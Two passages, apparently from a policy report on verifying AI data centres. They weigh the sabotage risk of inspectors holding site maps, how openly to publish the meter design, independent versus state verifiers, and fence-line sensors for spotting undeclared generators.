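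Inspectors would also hold a map of a site's power supplies and network links, which would be valuable to a saboteur. Simple meters with no internet connection reduce the risk, but the map still needs protection. Publishing the equipment's design lets outside experts find flaws, including ones an operator could exploit. Baker and colleagues lean toward publishing some details and keeping others confidential.

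An operator may trust an independent verifier more readily than a foreign government with its own AI companies, but an independent body would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence agencies. Nearby residents may also want a separate source of information. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Colorado Can Mandate Data Center Transparency* (2026) recommends reporting electricity and water use and monitoring air quality and temperature at the fence. Sensors at the fence reveal almost nothing about an AI model, but they could give a verifier an early sign of an undeclared generator.
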